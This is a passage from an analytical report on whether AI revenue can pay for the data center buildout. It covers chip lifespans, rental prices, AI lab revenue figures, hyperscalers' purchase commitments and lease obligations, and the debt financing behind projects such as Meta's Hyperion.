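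Zeoli also corrects a widely repeated chip failure rate of 9% a year, which comes from a 54-day training run at Meta. Meta counted interruptions to the run, many of which a restart can fix. At an American supercomputing center, operators replaced fewer than 1% of their Nvidia A100 and H100 chips a year.

Older chips can also move to less demanding work. Lee and Greenbaum suggest that companies could train new models on the latest chips and use older ones to run some finished models or generate training data. Microsoft's Satya Nadella argued in November 2026 that better software can keep old hardware productive for longer. But Rajgopal points out in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (2026) that a chip can keep working without the investment earning enough, so a company can choose the right useful life for its chips and still make a bad investment.

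### What rents and lenders reveal

Rental prices are a more direct test of useful life than the age of working machines, but analysts interpret them differently. Brightman reports that the hourly rent of an H100, which Nvidia launched in 2022, fell from a peak near $8 in 2024 to below $3 in late 2025 and below $1 in early 2026. Lee and Greenbaum wrote in May 2026 that rents for the H100 and the older A100 were still high enough to suggest useful lives of five to six years or more.

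Much of the disagreement may come from using different prices. Brightman's figure below $1 is for the spot market, where customers rent spare capacity without a long contract. Hyperscaler rates and a broader price index were still between $2 and $3 in December 2025. Lee and Greenbaum acknowledge that a shortage of computing could be supporting the rents they cite.

Whether an owner can recover the cost of a chip depends heavily on the hourly price. If customers use the chip 60% of the time, as Brightman assumes, it brings in about $42,000 a year at $8 an hour, $13,000 at $2.50 and $5,300 at $1. On Van Nieuwerburgh's assumptions, a $40,000 chip has a capital charge of about $9,200 a year. At $2.50 an hour, the owner would need to have 70% of revenue left after operating costs to cover that charge. At $1, revenue would fall short even if running the chip cost nothing.

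Brightman concludes that a chip's economic life is closer to three years than five. He calculates that in the fourth year, the chip's revenue falls below its full cost, including depreciation and a return. But the chip stays in service because it still earns more than it costs to run. The three-year case in Van Nieuwerburgh's model leaves out those later earnings, so it overstates the revenue required for chips like this.

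How quickly rents fall matters as much as how long chips last. The table shows two ways for $100 of equipment to earn a 10% return over six years. In one, the cash left after running costs stays the same every year. In the other, it falls by an illustrative 30% a year.

| Year | Level cash | Cash falling 30% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $23.0 | $42.8 |
| 2 | $23.0 | $30.0 |
| 3 | $23.0 | $21.0 |
| 4 | $23.0 | $14.7 |
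| 5 | $23.0 | $10.3 |
| 6 | $23.0 | $7.2 |

If cash falls each year, equipment that works for six years provides about 80% of its value to investors in the first three, after allowing for the 10% return. It can still be a good investment if early rents are high enough. But if cash starts at $23 a year and falls by 30% annually, the equipment brings in only $68 over its whole life. The owner loses about a third of the purchase price, even though the chips last the full six years assumed in the accounts.

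Resale prices would be useful evidence, but Rajgopal notes that the market for used AI chips is thin. One reason is that lenders restrict sales. According to *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), the credit agreements of CoreWeave and two other neoclouds prevent them from selling their AI servers in the ordinary course of business. Cape Fear argues that the servers' value will depend on what they earn after their first rental contract ends. For chips just bought and rented out on multi-year contracts, nobody will know those later earnings until close to the end of the decade.

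Lenders seem comfortable assuming that chips last five or six years, although they have other protection. CoreWeave's lenders agreed to a schedule that reduces a chip's value evenly to zero over six years. Epoch AI describes a $34.5 billion loan for chips that Anthropic will lease, with its lease payments repaying the loan over five years. The chip designer Broadcom guarantees $30 billion of the loan. These lenders are therefore relying more on Anthropic and Broadcom than on what the chips would rent for after five years.

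The case for keeping old chips also depends on whether chips or electricity is harder to get. If chips are scarce, an old one is worth running for any customer who will pay more than its running costs. If electricity is scarce, the old chip uses power that a newer one could do more with. Brightman gives the example of a 50-megawatt data center that can't get more power. If new chips do twice as much work per watt, the owner can double the site's computing only by replacing chips that still work. Many sites are short of power, so their owners could have good reason to replace chips early.

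The evidence favors a working life of about six years, with the equipment earning much more at the start. Current rents don't suggest that a three-year life is most likely, but the three-year case is still useful as a warning about fast replacement.

### What decides the size of the buildout

Chip life also affects companies' total spending. Lee and Greenbaum call it the most influential of four assumptions behind their $7.6 trillion baseline, ahead of data center costs, the mix of chips and construction delays. If chips last four years instead of six, more frequent replacement can add hundreds of billions of dollars to spending over several years. A shorter life therefore increases both the total investment and the revenue needed per dollar invested.

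Data center buildings could become obsolete early too. Lee and Greenbaum warn that sites designed less than two years ago may not have enough power and cooling for the next generation of chips. But if buildings and power systems last only ten years, Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate of the required revenue rises by just 8%, because they are the smaller and longer-lived part of the investment.

Nvidia's gross margin on data center chips is about 75%, so competitors have room to charge less. But in their baseline, Lee and Greenbaum mostly assume that buyers would spend the savings on more computing, which would leave total spending and required revenue about the same.

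In the base case, delays change when companies build but not how much they spend in total. Delays still raise required revenue, because investors want a return on money tied up in unfinished projects. If a fully paid-for data center waits a year for electricity, a 10% required return raises the amount it has to recover by 10%. That is a bigger effect than raising the required return to 12%.

Brightman also estimates that if hardware has a three-year economic life, only about $215 billion of the $650 billion of capex expected in 2026 will be net investment that adds to capacity. The rest will make up for older hardware losing its value. His figures are consistent with applying the three-year life to all capex, including buildings. But Microsoft (2026) reported that only about two-thirds of its capex in the June quarter was for short-lived assets, mainly processors. Applying the three-year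 life to only two-thirds of the $650 billion would leave roughly half of the total as net investment.

### The return method applied to Bain's construction forecast

Bain expects $5 trillion to $6.5 trillion of data center construction by 2030. In Van Nieuwerburgh's base case, the annual capital charge is about 19% of the investment. The table applies this charge, and the charges under other assumptions, to Bain's range.

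| Assumptions | Capital charge | Required revenue on $5 trillion | Required revenue on $6.5 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 19% | $1.9 trillion | $2.5 trillion |
| 12% return | 21% | $2.1 trillion | $2.7 trillion |
| Margin of one-third | 19% | $2.9 trillion | $3.8 trillion |
| Three-year equipment | 31% | $3.1 trillion | $4.0 trillion |
| Three-year equipment and a margin of one-third | 31% | $4.7 trillion | $6.1 trillion |

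The revenue requirement reaches Bain's $6 trillion only with the most expensive combination of assumptions and construction at the top of its range. If rents fell by 30% a year, the base-case requirement for 2031 would be about 10% higher, because much of the equipment would still be in its early, high-earning years.

The two estimates differ because the return method multiplies accumulated investment, while Bain's multiplies spending in 2031 alone. In the base case, each dollar of accumulated investment needs about 38 cents of revenue a year. Bain's 25% ratio requires $4 of revenue for each dollar spent in 2031. For the return method to reach $6 trillion with a 50% margin, the industry would need about $15.6 trillion of data centers and equipment in use, more than twice the top of Bain's construction range.

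The comparison is inexact because Bain's construction total ends in 2030 and the $6 trillion is for 2031. If everything bought with the $1.5 trillion of spending in 2031 were also in use for a full year, it would add about $0.6 trillion to the base-case requirement.

The construction total also leaves out existing data centers, which have roughly 75 gigawatts of capacity. If these had cost as much per gigawatt as the new ones, they would need another $1.0 trillion to $1.2 trillion of revenue a year. That estimate is probably too high, since many are older, cheaper sites that provide ordinary cloud services. With both additions, the base-case requirement would still be only about $3.5 trillion to $4.3 trillion a year.

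### One year of spending or several

Some estimates are much lower because they cover only one year's purchases. The venture capitalist Tunguz (2026), in *The 12x Bet on AI*, calculates that $431 billion of AI capex in 2026 needs $180 billion of annual revenue. He spreads the cost over five years, adds 5% interest, and assumes a 60% margin:

($86 billion + $22 billion) ÷ 0.60 = $180 billion

With a three-year life, the result is $276 billion. Tunguz compares the $180 billion with $35 billion of existing AI revenue and concludes that the hyperscalers are betting on fivefold growth within five years.

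That growth would cover only the equipment the hyperscalers buy in 2026. They will keep buying more, and they also have to recover the cost of the equipment that produces the existing $35 billion. If they spend $431 billion every year for five years, they will need about $900 billion of annual revenue to pay for all that equipment, which is 26 times the existing amount.

Tunguz's method requires 42 cents of annual revenue for each dollar invested, close to Van Nieuwerburgh's 39 cents, although Tunguz's total of $180 billion looks far more optimistic than Van Nieuwerburgh's $3.55 trillion. If hyperscaler capex follows Bain's path from 2026 through 2030, Tunguz's method requires $2.1 trillion of revenue in 2031, compared with $2.0 trillion in Van Nieuwerburgh's base case.

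## How far AI revenue falls short today

Customers now spend somewhere between $150 billion and $300 billion a year on AI. That is 2.5% to 5% of Bain's $6 trillion, and far below the $2.0 trillion to $2.6 trillion that the return method gives for 2031 on Bain's spending path. The range for current spending is wide because nobody publishes a total, and adding up AI companies' revenues would double-count what they sell to each other.

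### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic together take in more than $100 billion a year. Anthropic's figures are more reliable because it had to file accounts before selling shares to the public in November 2026. Its revenue was $4.73 billion in the first quarter, according to Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026). *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run* (Ehsan, 2026) cites the filing for revenue of $11.56 billion in the second quarter and $16.96 billion in the third. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue a year earlier was $1.38 billion.

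OpenAI is still private, so its figures come mostly from leaks. The Next Web reported in November that the company took in $10 billion in the third quarter, almost three times as much as a year before. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that this was 50% more than in the second quarter, which puts second-quarter revenue at about $6.7 billion.

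Most headlines use annualized revenue instead. The table combines figures from Epoch AI, Axios, Ehsan, Fortune (2026), Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, and Forlini's *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (2026).

| Date | Anthropic, annualized | OpenAI, annualized |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Under $9 billion | |
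| February 2026 | $14 billion | Over $25 billion |
| March 2026 | $19 billion | |
| April 2026 | $30 billion | |
| May 2026 | Over $47 billion | |
| August 2026 | Over $65 billion | Over $40 billion |
| End of September 2026 | About $71 billion | About $50 billion |
| End of October 2026 | About $81 billion | |
| End of November 2026 | | About $50 billion |

Anthropic calculates its annual run-rate revenue by adding 13 times its usage fees for the past 28 days to 12 times its monthly subscription revenue, so one busy month can raise the figure a lot. Four times its third-quarter revenue is $68 billion, a little below the $71 billion run rate at the end of September and well below the $81 billion at the end of October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) says the calculation relies on internal data that no outsider has verified.

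OpenAI would not tell Forlini how it calculates its own figure of $50 billion, but Landymore describes a similar mixture of current subscriptions and projected usage. The figure is 25% more than four times OpenAI's third-quarter revenue, and rapid growth during the quarter could explain the difference. If the figure is sound, OpenAI should take in about $12.5 billion in the fourth quarter even without further growth.

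### Which sales can be added together

Adding the cloud providers' revenue to these figures would count some of the same money twice. OpenAI paid Microsoft $10 billion in the third quarter, according to dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026), a German article labeled as AI-assisted. If that is right, OpenAI paid Microsoft as much as it collected from all its customers, and since it also has staff and other suppliers to pay, investors must have covered part of its costs.

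The neoclouds' revenue overlaps with the labs' in the same way, because AI labs are major customers of neoclouds. Anthropic, for example, buys computing from the neoclouds Nscale and Lambda and leases data center space through another, Fluidstack. CoreWeave's revenue is about $2.1 billion a quarter, judging by the 48% margin that Cape Fear Advisors calculated, but the total should include only the revenue that neoclouds get from customers outside the AI industry.

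Sales through partners are harder to count. In a hypothetical example, a business pays Microsoft $10 to use an OpenAI model on Azure, and Microsoft passes $2 of it to OpenAI. OpenAI could report either the $2 or the full $10 as revenue. Both are defensible, but the choice greatly changes how large the company appears.

This is why OpenAI's reported revenue seemed to collapse in October. News outlets had put it at $70 billion in September. Sources then told Axios that this was an adjusted figure that counted partner sales in full, as Anthropic does, and that the usual figure was $20 billion lower. Share prices fell (Wheatley, 2026, *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*), although no customer had spent any less. The adjustment also affects the comparison with Anthropic. With partner sales counted in full at both companies, OpenAI was at $70 billion and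 Anthropic at $71 billion at the end of September.

The full count is better for comparison with Bain's $6 trillion, because the aim is to measure what final customers pay. But the partner's share must then be subtracted from the partner's own sales so that it isn't counted twice.

### A total for customer spending

The largest unknown is how much customers other than the labs spend on AI at Microsoft, Amazon and Google. The growth of the three companies' cloud businesses gives a rough range. Bishop puts Azure's third-quarter revenue at $33.2 billion, up 48% in a year. Ehsan puts AWS's at $46.0 billion, up 39%, and reports that Google Cloud grew 103%. Alphabet reported $15.2 billion of cloud revenue for the same quarter of 2025, so Google Cloud now takes in about $31 billion a quarter.

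Together the three businesses took in about $110 billion, compared with $71 billion a year earlier. At an annual rate, the increase is $157 billion. About $40 billion of that comes from OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, at their third-quarter rate. Anthropic spent $12.1 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, or about $24 billion a year, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). Without these two customers, the increase is $93 billion a year.

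Some of the $93 billion is ordinary cloud business, such as storage and databases. If ordinary services grew by 20%, they would account for $57 billion, leaving $36 billion for AI. If they did not grow, the full $93 billion would be AI spending. This method is crude because it leaves out AI sales that the cloud businesses already had a year ago, and it subtracts everything the two labs pay, although some of those payments aren't new either. On the other hand, Anthropic has probably been paying more since June.

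| Source of customer spending, at a yearly rate | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $40 billion | $50 billion |
| Anthropic | $68 billion | $81 billion |
| Other customers' AI spending at the three cloud businesses | $36 billion | $93 billion |
| Everything else | $10 billion | $75 billion |
| Total | $154 billion | $299 billion |

The low case uses third-quarter revenue for the two labs, and the high case uses their latest annualized figures. The high case lists $50 billion for OpenAI instead of $70 billion because OpenAI's partner sales are counted in the cloud row.

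The "Everything else" row is a guess. It covers smaller labs, consumer subscriptions from Google and others, the neoclouds' outside customers, and the markup application companies add to the models they resell. It also covers Microsoft's Copilot assistants, which the company sells mostly outside Azure. Millward reports that the number of Copilot customers paying by usage rose more than 75% in the third quarter, but without a dollar amount, that growth rate is little help in estimating the total. Without this row, the total would be $144 billion to $224 billion.

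None of this includes the extra advertising that Google and Meta sell because AI has improved their targeting.

### How fast revenue has to grow

The next table shows the yearly revenue growth needed over five years from three starting points. The target in the middle column is the $2.6 trillion that the return method gives for Bain's spending forecast, and the target in the last column is the most that Bain thinks existing products could earn.

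| Customer spending now | To reach $6 trillion | To reach $2.6 trillion | To reach $1.8 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150 billion | 109% a year | 77% a year | 64% a year |
| $200 billion | 97% a year | 67% a year | 55% a year |
| $300 billion | 82% a year | 54% a year | 43% a year |

These growth rates are slightly too low. The $6 trillion is a whole year's revenue, so growth should be measured to the middle of 2031, which is less than five years away. This correction raises the 109% rate to about 113% and the 82% rate to about 90%.

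The two big labs have been growing much faster than that. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 12 times what it was a year earlier, and the two labs' combined revenue was more than five times as high. The number of customers paying Anthropic at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to 11,900, so the growth doesn't depend on a handful of very large buyers.

But growth like this can't continue for long. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose at least ninefold in the eleven months to October 2026. At that pace, Anthropic alone would pass $6 trillion in August 2028. The company expects growth to slow and warns in its filing that the slowdown could be sharp.

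Anthropic's revenue growth has already slowed. Revenue rose 144% from the first quarter to the second and 47% from the second to the third. The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026) attributes the slowdown to competition from OpenAI and from cheaper models, many of them Chinese. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) blamed several unpopular models and possibly a seasonal dip in usage, and expected growth to pick up in the fourth quarter. October's 14% rise in annualized revenue fits that prediction, although it is only one month.

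Even the slower pace is more than enough for now. The required growth of 109% a year is about 20% a quarter, and the two labs' combined revenue rose 48% in the third quarter. But the industry has to sustain 109% annual growth for five years, while the dollar amounts get much larger. Starting from $150 billion, revenue would reach $2.9 trillion in the fourth year and would then have to rise by another $3.1 trillion in the fifth. That one-year increase is about half of what the world spends on all information technology in 2026.

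AI companies' revenue growth can stop suddenly. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about the same at the end of November as two months earlier, and about 20% below what the company had expected, according to the Wall Street Journal report that Forlini cites. The report attributes this partly to the poor reception of OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2. OpenAI says that it is still growing rapidly and that its annualized revenue from business customers doubled in the third quarter. The third-quarter figure doesn't contradict the report, which covers the following two months.

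Two months of flat revenue at OpenAI are weak evidence about the industry's growth if its customers are moving to rivals. Anthropic added $10 billion of annualized revenue in October. If OpenAI stayed at $50 billion that month, the two companies' combined revenue grew by 8%, more than the 6.3% a month needed to grow 109% a year. Customers who switch to a cheaper model are a bigger problem, because the industry then earns less for the same work. If OpenAI never grew again, the rest of the industry would have to grow by about 120% a year to make up for it.

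Most of the labs' customers are also free to leave. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, and Kahn reports that many of them can cut back or cancel with little or no notice. In June, Anthropic's customers had contracts for about $10.8 billion of future purchases, less than the company took in during the second quarter.

Reaching $1.8 trillion would require growth of only 43% to 64% a year. Azure is growing at close to that rate now, on revenue of more than $130 billion a year, and AWS is a little slower at 39%. Of the three cloud businesses, only Google Cloud is growing at close to the pace needed to reach $6 trillion. Its 103% growth would be enough if starting revenue were $200 billion but not $150 billion, and part of that growth comes from selling computing to Anthropic.

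To reach Gartner's forecast of $4.4 trillion for AI software, services and consumer products by 2030, revenue would have to grow even faster than to meet Bain's requirement. It would have to grow 133% a year for four years from $150 billion, or 96% a year from $300 billion. Gartner almost certainly counts more products as AI than are included in the total above, so its starting figure would be larger.

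### What this year's spending requires

Comparing 2026 revenue with a requirement for 2031 is a little unfair, because most of the data centers behind that requirement don't exist yet. Applying Bain's ratio to this year's spending is fairer. If capex is 25% of revenue, the five hyperscalers' $780 billion of capex requires $3.1 trillion of revenue this year.

The hyperscalers' other businesses supply much of that revenue. The five companies had combined sales of about $1.7 trillion in 2025, and growth of 15% to 20% would take them to about $2 trillion in 2026. That is roughly $1.1 trillion less than Bain's ratio requires. Microsoft is further from the ratio than the group as a whole. Its capex was $45.2 billion in the third quarter, or 49% of its revenue, so it would need nearly twice its current sales to bring that share down to 25%.

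Some of the $780 billion in capex supports older businesses such as retail and search advertising, so AI revenue doesn't have to cover all of it. The five companies spent $155 billion in 2022, before the boom. If their older businesses still need that much, the other $625 billion is for AI, and by Bain's ratio, that would require $2.5 trillion of AI revenue. Customers now spend 6% to 12% of that amount on AI.

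The return method gives a much smaller gap. In the reconstruction of Gartner's estimate, the AI data centers in use worldwide in 2026 need about $0.4 trillion of revenue to earn a 12% return. Companies have bought most of their AI equipment in the past two years, and some of it isn't running yet, so they still have fairly little to earn a return on. Customer spending of $150 billion to $300 billion is 38% to 75% of the $0.4 trillion. But the $0.4 trillion has to reach the data centers' owners, and much of what customers pay goes to others.

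### Gartner's 30% share

Hong reports that Gartner expects no more than 30% of AI revenue to count toward the return on data centers. Dina (2026) reports in *Gartner warns $3.5tn of AI infrastructure spending is at write-down risk* that Gartner expects less than half of AI revenue to go to providers with significant infrastructure of their own, because many companies that sell AI models and applications own few data centers. The owners also have to pay for software and sales staff. If they received 50% of AI revenue and credited three-fifths of that to their data centers, the result would be Gartner's 30%.

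A company without data centers still has to rent computing from someone, and that money does reach an owner. Anthropic's accounts show how much this can matter. In the first half of 2026, the company had revenue of $16.28 billion. Serving its customers cost $2.4 billion, or 15% of revenue, and computing for research cost another $9.7 billion, or 60%. Gartner's 30% is twice the first share but less than half of the two combined. (Anthropic says it earns more than two dollars for every dollar it spends on computing infrastructure, so it must be using a narrower measure or a later period.)

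Anthropic's cost of serving customers has fallen very quickly as a share of revenue, to 15%. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times as high as a year earlier, while that cost rose by only 135%, so the share must have been close to 90% in the first half of 2025. Anthropic now charges far more than it pays for the computing its customers use, and it puts most of the difference into research on future models. If it cut that research, data center owners would lose most of what they now receive from it, even if its customers kept spending as much. A 30% share looks low for 2026, but it is a plausible forecast for a time when labs do less training relative to their sales.

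At Gartner's share, today's customer spending would bring data center owners $45 billion to $90 billion a year, at most a quarter of the $400 billion they need. At the roughly 74% that Anthropic spent on computing, they would get $114 billion to $221 billion, at most slightly more than half of what they need. They currently receive more than customer spending alone would provide because investors pay part of the labs' bills. OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, according to a report in The Information that Forlini cites.

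## Whether a shortfall would mean less building or large losses

If AI revenue stays well below what is needed to pay for data centers, companies can build less. Bain sets required revenue at four times the year's capex, so each $100 billion cut from 2031 spending lowers the requirement by $400 billion. On one view, companies that see weak sales will not spend $1.5 trillion that year, and their cuts will close the gap. The opposing view is that the cuts would come too late, because companies have already spent much of the money or signed contracts to spend it. The outcome depends on how much spending they can still cancel when they learn that revenue is weak.

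### Spent, promised and projected

The table separates the hyperscalers' spending by how firmly they have committed to it.

| Kind of spending | Amount | How binding it is |
|---|---|---|
| Capex in 2025 and 2026 | $1.2 trillion | Spent, or nearly so |
| Leases signed but not started | $1.3 trillion | Binding if the landlord delivers, with payments over many years |
| Purchase commitments | Alphabet $924 billion, Meta $455 billion, Amazon $254 billion | Mostly binding, but each company counts differently |
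| Capex from 2027 through 2031 on Bain's path | $5.9 trillion | Projected, though purchase commitments cover part of it |

The lease total comes from Sean's *Leases Not Yet Commenced* (2026), which adds up figures from the five hyperscalers' latest filings. A lease starts when the landlord hands over a finished building with working power, which can be years after the tenant signs. Until then the tenant pays no rent and mentions the lease only in a footnote to its accounts. In one quarter, future payments on leases that had not yet started grew by 27.5% at Meta and 53.2% at Alphabet.

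The hyperscalers as a group can probably afford the rent. If the leases averaged 15 years, the $1.3 trillion would come to about $87 billion a year, or 4% of the five companies' combined sales in 2026. The leases are mostly for buildings and power, which account for only a third of the cost of Van Nieuwerburgh's campus. A company that has leased too many buildings can leave some empty and not buy chips for them.

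Purchase commitments are harder to escape because many of them are for the equipment itself. Sean's *Purchase Commitments, Explained* (2026) shows how much the companies differ. Amazon has committed to buy $63.9 billion of property and equipment in 2027, less than its capex in the third quarter of 2026, so it could cancel most of next year's spending. Alphabet has $213 billion of commitments due within 12 months, about a year of capex at its third-quarter rate. Another $711 billion is due later, which would average $167 billion a year if Alphabet paid it all by the end of 2031.

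However, Alphabet's figure is a maximum and includes energy, content licenses and components for products it sells. Meta and Amazon count only the minimum when a contract allows a range, and Microsoft publishes no total. Adding the figures would also count some money twice, because Meta's commitments include computing it rents from cloud companies.

Even so, most of the projected $5.9 trillion is probably still uncommitted. If Microsoft and Oracle have each committed as much as the other three have on average, the five companies' purchase commitments total about $2.7 trillion, and some of that isn't capex.

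A broader count by the rating agency Moody's found $2.8 trillion of leases, purchase commitments and guarantees at the five hyperscalers in September, up from $350 billion in 2023 (All-Weather Media, *Moody's warns of AI credit risks*, 2026). A Federal Reserve report in November put the total for seven companies at $3 trillion (Lichtenberg, *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, 2026).

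The hyperscalers signed many of these contracts because AI labs had promised to buy the computing. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts $730 billion of signed computing contracts for OpenAI and $672 billion for Anthropic. About $442 billion of Anthropic's total is non-cancelable. Most of OpenAI's contracts have no publicly known cancellation terms.

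The $442 billion equals six and a half years of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. If a lab stopped paying its suppliers, they would lose that income but still owe rent to their landlords.

### How soon companies would have to stop

The next table assumes that the hyperscalers follow Bain's path, then stop expanding and only replace worn-out equipment. The required revenue is 38 cents a year for each dollar invested, as in Van Nieuwerburgh's base case.

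| Last year of expansion | Spending since the start of 2026 | Required revenue afterward |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.8 trillion | $0.3 trillion |
| 2027 | $1.7 trillion | $0.6 trillion |
| 2028 | $2.7 trillion | $1.0 trillion |
| 2029 | $3.8 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
| 2030 | $5.2 trillion | $2.0 trillion |

Bain thinks existing products could earn $1.2 trillion to $1.8 trillion a year by 2031. Even the low end would pay for everything built through 2028 if all the money reached the data centers' owners. If the owners received 60% of it, as in the earlier $20 subscription example, they would have to stop building after 2027.

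Companies may not notice weak demand in time to build less. Second Order by TKN's *Hyperscalers Stack* (2026) reports that AWS describes itself as sold out into 2028. If other hyperscalers are in a similar position, weak demand might not show up in their sales until they have spent another $1.9 trillion. Each company also has a reason to keep building while its rivals do, since the first to stop could lose customers to the rest.

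### Gartner's estimate of write-downs

Gartner estimates that if providers keep spending at their current pace, they will have over $3.5 trillion of AI infrastructure "exposed to impairment", or at risk of write-downs, by the end of 2030. Gibson (2026), in *$3,5trn of AI infrastructure spend risks being exposed to impairment*, puts the figure at more than $4 trillion through 2032 under the same condition.

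Most of that money has not been spent. Gartner forecasts $7.5 trillion of spending from 2025 through 2030, and companies will have spent about $1.5 trillion of it by the end of 2026. Even if everything bought with that $1.5 trillion became worthless, the loss would be less than half of $3.5 trillion.

Gartner also probably does not expect owners to lose the full $3.5 trillion. If equipment lasts six years and buildings last 20, assets bought on Gartner's path would have a recorded value of about $5.2 trillion at the end of 2030, including $3.0 trillion of equipment. Losing $3.5 trillion would mean writing off all the equipment and almost a quarter of the value of the buildings. "Exposed" more plausibly describes assets that might lose some of their value. If $3.5 trillion of assets lost 30% of their value, the loss would be about $1 trillion.

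### Where the money comes from

How a company pays for a data center determines who bears the loss. If it uses its own cash, its shareholders bear the loss, but the company has no loan to repay on the data center. If it borrows, it must repay the lenders even when the data center earns too little.

The hyperscalers used to fund their capital spending mostly from their own cash. In the September draft of his paper, Van Nieuwerburgh projects that it will exceed $800 billion in 2026, up from about $97 billion in 2020. That would for the first time exceed their combined operating cash flow, the cash their businesses bring in before capital spending.

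Leases, joint ventures and loans make up the difference. Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that outside investors will provide more than half of the $2.9 trillion the hyperscalers need for additional computing from 2025 through 2028. About $800 billion would come from *private credit*, which is direct lending by investment funds. Companies can also sell shares. Second Order by TKN reports that Meta is selling $35 billion of stock. Meta doesn't have to repay the new shareholders, though they can lose money.

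*Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, puts outstanding private credit to AI-related companies at more than $200 billion. These companies pay 6.2 percentage points above benchmark interest rates, compared with 6.1 points for other companies. The bulletin concludes that these ordinary loan terms conflict with the very high share prices of AI companies, so either lenders are underestimating the risk or shareholders are expecting too much. But both groups could be right, because shareholders gain if AI does extremely well, while lenders only get their money back with interest.

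### Hyperion

Meta's Hyperion project shows how much debt a single data center can carry. Meta had owned all of the 2-gigawatt project, then sold 80% of the equity to the investment firm Blue Owl for about $2.5 billion. In October 2025 their joint venture borrowed $27 billion against assets of about $30 billion, leaving about $3 billion as the owners' share.

| Fall in the project's value | Value | Left for the owners | Lenders' shortfall before any guarantee |
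|---|---|---|---|
| None | $30.0 billion | $3.0 billion | None |
| 5% | $28.5 billion | $1.5 billion | None |
| 10% | $27.0 billion | Nothing | None |
| 30% | $21.0 billion | Nothing | $6.0 billion |

If debt supplies 90% of the capital, a 10% fall in value wipes out the owners' share. Debt was 25% of Meta's capital at the end of 2025, and a company financed that way could lose 75% of its value before its shareholders had nothing left.

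Such a fall would not by itself stop the joint venture from paying its lenders, because Meta's rent can cover the interest of about $1.8 billion a year whatever the site would sell for. Meta has arranged five consecutive four-year leases, starting in 2029, and can leave at the end of each one. If AI sales were weak in 2031, Meta could not leave until 2033. If it left then, its guarantee of a minimum sale price would apply. If that minimum were, hypothetically, $25 billion and the site sold for $18 billion, Meta would owe $7 billion.

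Meta will either pay more rent or be liable under the guarantee, but Van Nieuwerburgh notes that neither obligation appears on its balance sheet. He estimates that the arrangement's interest rate is at least one percentage point higher than Meta would have paid on its own bonds, which adds more than $5 billion in interest over the life of the debt.

The $30 billion appears to exclude the chips, because it works out to $15 billion per gigawatt, the price that Lee and Greenbaum give for a data center without chips. At Van Nieuwerburgh's prices, filling 2 gigawatts with computing equipment would cost about $56 billion more. If demand looked weak before the site opened, Meta could still avoid spending much of that $56 billion, but it would have to pay rent on the buildings.

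### Whether lenders will stop the building

Lenders could limit the losses by refusing to finance more construction. Epoch AI found little sign of this in an August 2026 study of Anthropic. Anthropic had less than $9 billion of annualized revenue when it announced a $50 billion building program in November 2025. Investors have since provided or committed nearly $50 billion of debt for it, including the $34.5 billion chip loan and about $15.2 billion for five data centers. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on computing growth at the leading labs.

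Larger companies protect most of these lenders. Broadcom supports $30 billion of the chip loan, and Google covers part of the lenders' potential losses on the data centers. The lenders who provided the other $4.5 billion for chips have no such support and are last in line for repayment. They charge 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on the largest protected part of the loan. Some investors will therefore take the risk of lending to Anthropic without a guarantee, but at a higher interest rate.

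Epoch AI's evidence suggests that a sudden halt in construction is less likely, but that large losses are more likely if revenue falls short, because companies that can borrow easily can build further ahead of their sales. Broadcom and its partners want to finance over 20 gigawatts of equipment for AI labs through 2028. At the first deal's price, 20 gigawatts would cost up to $690 billion.

The lenders have some control over how much they risk. They release the money for Anthropic's chips in about 16 stages, as the equipment arrives, and expect to have paid out around $24 billion by summer 2027. If Anthropic failed before then, the lenders would have paid only for equipment already delivered.

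Anthropic's revenue grew more than fivefold in the six months after it announced the program, so its experience provides little evidence of how lenders would treat a lab with falling sales. Credit conditions have also worsened since August. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on November 26, describes higher bond yields and repeated swings in investors' expectations about AI earnings.

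The Bank warns that AI financing is "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes trouble in one part of the financial system more likely to spread. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports the Bank's estimate that hyperscalers will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds this year, over twice as much as in 2025. The hyperscalers' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments exceed $4 trillion. The Bank thinks these debts and commitments could come under strain if investors lowered their expectations for AI revenue. Investors who lost money on AI shares might then have to sell other assets, including government bonds.

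The $4 trillion combines existing debt with leases, purchases and guarantees, and it includes SpaceX as well as the five hyperscalers. Faisal (2026) points out in *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* that it is not an estimate of losses. So far, the Bank has found that market swings have limited effects on other markets and that Britain's financial system is resilient.

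### Why neoclouds are more exposed

Hyperscalers can absorb losses that would ruin a neocloud. Hong reports that Gartner expects income from their large advertising, software and retail businesses to help support their AI investments. They can also build less. Halving this year's $780 billion of capex would free $390 billion, more than they are borrowing through AI-related bonds.

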